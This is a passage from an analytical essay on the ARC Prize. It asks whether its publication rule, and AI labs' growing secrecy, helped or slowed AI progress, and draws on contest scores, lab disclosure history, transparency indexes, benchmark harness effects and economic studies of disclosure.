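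These cases are also relevant to the worry that publication makes crowding worse. ARC Prize attributed the top scores of both 2024 and 2025 to the same basic approach of ordinary deep learning with altered training examples and adaptation to each puzzle. By July 2024, only six teams had beaten the organisers' open-source starting templates. The papers were much more varied. One 2025 prize-winner, CompressARC, used a network with 76,000 parameters and no prior training, and solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. The variety probably comes from ARC Prize judging papers partly on their novelty compared with public research, while a high score on the puzzles earned the same money whether or not the method was new.

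### How much of the progress came from sharing

Compulsory publication cannot have caused the rise from 33% to 55.5% in 2024, because nobody had to publish until the contest was over, and the team with the best score never did. Attention, prize money and voluntary sharing may all have contributed. Cole was already in first place when the contest began, so much of the rise came from one team improving on its own work.

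The 2025 scores are hard to compare with those of 2024 because the puzzles changed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that scores drop by a factor of 2.5 to 3 from the first version of the benchmark to the second, ARC-AGI-2, whatever the approach. By that conversion, the ARChitects' 53.5% would be 18% to 21% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC's 24.03% is therefore a moderate improvement, and NVARC had roughly twice the computing power.

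The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is much cleaner because teams faced the same benchmark and had the same 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 processors. The winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25%. Press accounts of Chen's win do not explain how the system works or whether it uses any earlier entry, so it is too soon to credit the rise to published methods. The number of teams also grew almost sixfold, though this includes a second competition, and first prize tripled.

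Better models from large companies are a strong rival explanation. Nguyen and Trinh tried several models under the contest's limits, and their results suggest how much the choice of model mattered. Their work on NVARC's model raised its score by about four points. They scored 44.03% with Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, and 56.67% with its larger relative Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, both trained by Alibaba.

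Their contribution was still substantial. Qwen3.8-27B had scored only 26.81% before they reorganised how it used its 12 hours. They limited how long it could reason, started a first attempt at every puzzle before any second attempt, and had it write a program to check its answer against the examples. But the ARC Prize Foundation had already measured the original model at 42.36% with no time limit, so most of their gain came from getting the model to do within the contest's limits what it could already do without them. To fit the larger model, which has 125 billion parameters, they removed more than 200 of the 512 specialised sub-networks in each layer, freeing memory to work on more puzzles at once.

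Tufa Labs came to a similar view of The Duck, which runs an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and the ability to process images as well as text, rather than to hand-built tools. Nearly all the leading entries of 2024 and 2025 also started from a company's model. The ARChitects' first winning system used one from Nvidia, and Nvidia employees later beat the team with a system built on its method. Sharing was essential to this progress, but much of that sharing was done by companies that released model weights and are not bound by the contest's rule.

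Some entries don't use a company's pretrained weights. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, more than NVARC had scored the year before with a model about 50 times larger. Such a result is better evidence of new ideas than one that builds on pretrained weights.

Even with the code, other teams may lack the resources to develop it. The cloud company Lambda lent the ARChitects 16 H100 processors for the last two weeks of the 2025 contest, or up to 5,376 processor-hours, and had lent them other machines earlier. The main training run of their final system took 39 hours on eight H100s, or 312 processor-hours. A rival could repeat that run fairly cheaply but would struggle to pay for the failed experiments that led to it.

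AI tools may have sped up the contest too. Case and Danger used Claude to help with code and research. Such tools improved quickly between 2025 and 2026 and would have helped contestants whether or not anyone had to publish. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize thought that reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, while a lack of ideas was limiting efficiency. If so, a winning score in 2026 is weaker evidence about the value of sharing new ideas than it would have been in 2024.

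No parallel contest ran without the publication rule, so nobody can separate its effect from these other causes. The nearest comparison is the 2020 contest, which had no such rule. Its winner solved only 17% of the semi-private puzzles, but the organisers found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team. The two sets of puzzles differ, and 49% is a ceiling because no program combining the entries could always have picked the right team's answer. Still, the teams together knew far more than any one of them did, and they might have done much better by pooling their methods.

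## Evidence from outside the contest on secrecy and the pace of research

The founders' argument is about the whole field, so much of the evidence for and against it comes from outside the contest. This evidence includes the labs' publications, counts of research papers, results from commercial models, and two studies of what happens when researchers have to share.

### When the labs stopped publishing

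The labs became secretive gradually. In 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for several months, citing the risk of misuse, but it published the method. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still described the model's size, design and training data. The clearest break came in March 2023, when OpenAI left these details out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing competition and safety.

Google had already begun to limit what its researchers published. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff in February to share their work only after Google had turned it into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported tighter publication rules at Google DeepMind, including a six-month wait for generative AI papers that the company considered strategic.

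Dean's instruction came a month before the GPT-4 report, so Google was not copying OpenAI's refusal to describe that model. It came about three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which used the transformer Google had published. OpenAI did set off the change, but mainly by showing how much money a competitor could make from Google's research. This fits Knoop's explanation that market incentives were responsible better than Chollet's charge that OpenAI changed the game single-handedly.

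Companies also seem to disclose less about their finished models than they used to. Researchers from four American universities score them out of 100 on how much they reveal about topics such as training data and risks. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New criteria and four newly added companies, which all scored in the bottom half, may explain part of the drop. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the company published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025.

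Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* concludes that transparency depends mainly on what each company chooses, and much less on incentives across the industry. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. But the data suggest that incentives matter too. For disclosing how they build their models, the four companies that sell to other businesses scored on average about five times as many points as the other nine. IBM also does not make one of the leading models, so it has less to lose by publishing.

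### Whether research narrowed

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) sorted 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences by keyword. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of that year's 19,800 papers.

LLMs clearly took a much larger share of research, but other work grew too. Excluding language-model papers, there were about 8,400 papers in 2022 and 16,100 in 2025. Some of that growth came from another fashion, diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Excluding those papers as well still leaves about 14,000 in 2025. Chollet's argument depends on a decline in the amount or quality of work on other ideas, and the amount did not decline by these counts. His figure of "thousand times fewer people" in 2015 and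 2016 also looks like a large exaggeration, since the conferences' total output grew only eightfold between 2017 and 2025.

The count is limited because a paper on another subject may still rely on an LLM, and conference papers reveal little about how companies use their money and chips. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured variety more directly, by comparing the words and technical terms in pairs of papers. Computer science papers have become more alike as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI, while the similarity among physics and mathematics papers has hardly changed. So the founders are probably right that AI research became less varied relative to its size.

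It is much less clear that secrecy contributed to this surge, which Khanbayov and Kurban do not try to explain. The transformer and chain-of-thought prompting were both public, and many researchers adopted them partly because they could read how they worked. Better sharing might have led just as many researchers to the same methods sooner.

### A secret breakthrough and a published one

A closed lab made the biggest jump on the founders' own benchmark, which one would not expect if closed research was slowing progress towards AGI. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview solved 75.7% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at about $26 a puzzle, while GPT-4o had managed 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 172 times as much computing, o3-preview reached 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. Each additional puzzle solved therefore cost roughly $38,000,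 whereas ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Open research was not far behind on this benchmark. In the same post, Chollet noted that a large combination of contest entries could score 81% on the private puzzles with far less computing. No single team came close to that score, so it is better evidence of the teams' combined knowledge than of what any one team could build.

OpenAI's secrecy did hinder other researchers. The company told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles but gave no more details, and Chollet wrote that he could "only speculate" about how the system worked. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged them. He added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 at research on the same idea. If he was right, two labs spent many months on one idea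 without sharing their results, which is the duplication the founders complain about.

OpenAI then released a different version of o3 to the public, so outside researchers could never run the system that had set the record. ARC Prize measured the public version at 41% to 53% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on how long it reasoned, and below 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero and used fixed rules to reward it for correct answers and for keeping to the required format, according to the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. R1-Zero learned to reason at length without any human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then added some examples and further training to make R1's output easier to read.

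ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports ARC-AGI-1 scores of 14% for R1-Zero and 15.8% for R1. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, scored between 20.5% and 35%, so DeepSeek roughly matched o1's cheapest setting at about a seventh of the cost per puzzle. OpenAI's o3-preview scored far higher than DeepSeek's models.

The method mattered more than the scores. A month earlier, Chollet had criticised o3's approach for depending on reasoning examples labelled by experts. R1-Zero showed that a model could do without them in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small model that learned an arithmetic game, using less than $30 of computing. Nobody could have done the same with o3, and the Berkeley reproduction is probably the best example of what the founders want from openness.

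Even so, ARC Prize called R1 only "nearly" open source, because DeepSeek had not published a way to reproduce the weights from scratch. This omission is normal for open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

R1's effect on the contest is harder to trace. Several people told ARC Prize that they would use R1-style systems in 2025, but that year's winner still relied on test-time training. Open-weight reasoning models from Alibaba became important in 2026, though it is unclear how much R1 influenced them.

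### Comparing open and closed scores

At the end of 2025, closed models scored highest on ARC-AGI-2, but open entries cost far less per puzzle. The scores and costs per puzzle below come from ARC Prize (2025). Dividing cost by score gives the cost per solved puzzle.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle | Hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03% | $0.20 | $0.83 | Private |
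| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 | Semi-private |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 | Semi-private |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $30 | about $56 | Semi-private |

NVARC's program cost about a seventh as much per solved puzzle as Claude Opus 4.5 and less than a sixtieth as much as the system from Poetiq, a company whose software makes Gemini 3 Pro check and improve its answers. But harder puzzles are likely to cost more, and NVARC solved fewer of them. Poetiq paid roughly $130 for each puzzle it solved beyond what Gemini 3 Pro could do alone. The puzzle sets also differed, though the organisers had calibrated them against each other. And NVARC's $0.20 covers only the computing needed to run its program, while the commercial prices also help pay for the companies' research.

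Poetiq published its system's code, so anyone can study or improve it, but the code depends on a model that Google keeps closed. Poetiq reported a similar gain when it used Claude Opus 4.5 instead, at about $60 a puzzle. This suggests that researchers can share useful ideas about closed models, as long as they can pay for access.

The closed models may also have had an advantage that had little to do with their ability to learn. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found that the model used the benchmark's correct colour names, such as green for 3, although nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC or colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the training data. The organisers could not tell how much this raised the scores, or whether any company had included the material on purpose.

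### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1%. The scoring severely penalizes extra actions. It divides the human baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for that level rather than 10%.

Part of the problem was the test software, or harness, which passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's engineers explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model kept brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised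 old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated the average human tester's score at 48%.

The organisers had a good reason for using a plain harness. They wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, and testing a system designed for these games would also measure its designers' intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, which shows how large the designers' contribution can be. Jean-François Puget, from the team that won the 2025 contest, helped develop the system. But a harness that deletes a model's memory handicaps the model in a way that ordinary users never encounter.

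ARC Prize now reports results with both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which preserves the reasoning. The difference in scores was still large in December 2026. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

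The best open entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on a different hidden set, about level with GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness. The adapter results are probably a fairer comparison, because contestants write their own software around their models, and on those the closed leader was 27 points ahead. The result is still impressive for an offline program, given that the best closed models could barely play the games nine months earlier.

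### What is left of the "off-ramp"

LLM-based systems have also done things that few people expected in 2024. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

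Chollet was right on one point, that larger LLMs would not be enough. After testing o3-preview, he pointed out that nobody could have got its result by giving GPT-4 more computing power. He credited o3-preview with fixing the basic limitation of LLMs, that they could not recombine what they knew to solve an unfamiliar problem. He described it as a form of program search guided by deep learning, close to his own plan for AGI, although its "programs" were steps of reasoning in ordinary language that a computer could not simply run and check.

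But OpenAI added this missing part to an LLM, as Patel's friends had expected. If LLMs were an off-ramp, the labs would have had to turn back, and they did not. They have even made progress by Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. This comparison excludes the model's vast training before it plays a new game, so Chollet can still say that people learn far more from far less.

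He can also argue that LLMs may stop short of AGI. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether systems can create new ideas. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Still, the claim that LLMs led away from AGI now looks very weak.

### The missing comparison

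The claim about secrecy is harder to judge. Chollet said the field would have moved faster if the labs had kept publishing, which could be true however fast it actually moved. Testing this would require knowing how fast the field would have moved if OpenAI, Google and the others had shared their methods, with the same money and talent.

Chollet's estimate that secrecy and hype delayed AGI by 5-10 years is easier to test than his general claim, especially against his later forecast that AGI will arrive around 2030. Together, the estimate and the forecast imply that AGI would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025. A ten-year delay is impossible, since by Chollet's own account the labs were still sharing their best results in 2020. A five-year delay would mean that an open field could have done between 2020 and 2025 what the actual field will need ten years to do. If the slowdown began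 only with GPT-4 in 2023, an open field would have had to do seven years' work in two. The estimate was easier to reconcile with his forecast when he first made it, because he then expected AGI much later.

A smaller delay is quite possible. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. Even if secrets last only that long, the delays can add up. Suppose each advance builds on the previous one, and a different lab makes each of them after spending four months rediscovering what its rival already knew. Fifteen advances in a row would add five years of delay. In practice, a lab that makes an advance can usually build on it at once, and several labs work at the same time, so the real delay should be much shorter. The gap also measures only how quickly followers catch up, not what the leaders would have done with each other's results or how much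 less they would have spent if they had been forced to share.

### Two studies of disclosure

Economists have compared disclosure with secrecy in other settings. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran the field experiment closest to ARC Prize and published it in *Research Policy* in 2015. They divided 733 participants in an online programming contest into matched groups, all working on the same problem in computational biology. In one group, contestants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while in another, solutions stayed secret until the end.

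Early disclosure reduced participation and effort, presumably because contestants gained less from an idea that their rivals could copy. Average performance was still higher, because people concentrated on the approaches that worked best. Under secrecy, contestants tried a wider range of methods, with more uneven results.

The founders want sharing to reduce duplicated work, and it did, but they also want researchers to explore more directions, and sharing during the contest led participants to explore fewer. If AGI needs a new idea more than a better version of a known one, the wider search under secrecy could be worth the duplicated work. ARC Prize's annual cycle is a compromise, since teams can keep their methods secret during each round but must publish them to be paid. The mid-contest prizes of 2026 moved the cycle closer to early disclosure.

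The experiment is weaker evidence about frontier labs. Both groups disclosed their solutions in the end, so Boudreau and Lakhani compared early sharing with late sharing, while OpenAI may never publish how it trained GPT-4. The contest also lasted about two weeks and needed little money, so it could not test what happens when researchers need years of work and billions of dollars to find an idea.

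In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray and colleagues studied a longer-lasting change. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on techniques for engineering mice, including a Harvard patent on cancer-prone mice that it held under an exclusive licence. It placed heavy conditions on scientists who wanted to use the patented mice and techniques. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made access much easier for academics. Murray and colleagues compared research that built on the mice covered by the agreements with research that built on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. If both kinds of research would otherwise have followed similar trends, the difference in how they changed shows the effect of openness.

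After the agreements, more new researchers began working with the mice, and they explored a wider range of questions. Scientists created at least as many new engineered mice as before, so easier access did not seem to weaken the incentive to invent.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to the mice is a model with open weights. Scientists had already read about the mice in published papers before they gained the right to use them cheaply. Similarly, contestants who download a Qwen model get a tool they could not have made, even if Alibaba keeps its training data secret. The result on incentives applies less well to AI, because academics create mice to publish papers, using public grants, while a company that trains a frontier model has to earn back what it spent.

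The two studies found opposite effects on variety, perhaps because the people they studied had different goals. Everyone in the programming contest was competing on the same score, so the obvious use of a rival's solution was to improve it. Biologists earn credit for discovering something new, so they used the same mice to study different questions. ARC Prize offers both incentives, so published code is more likely to encourage varied approaches among teams competing for its paper prizes than among those competing for its score prizes.
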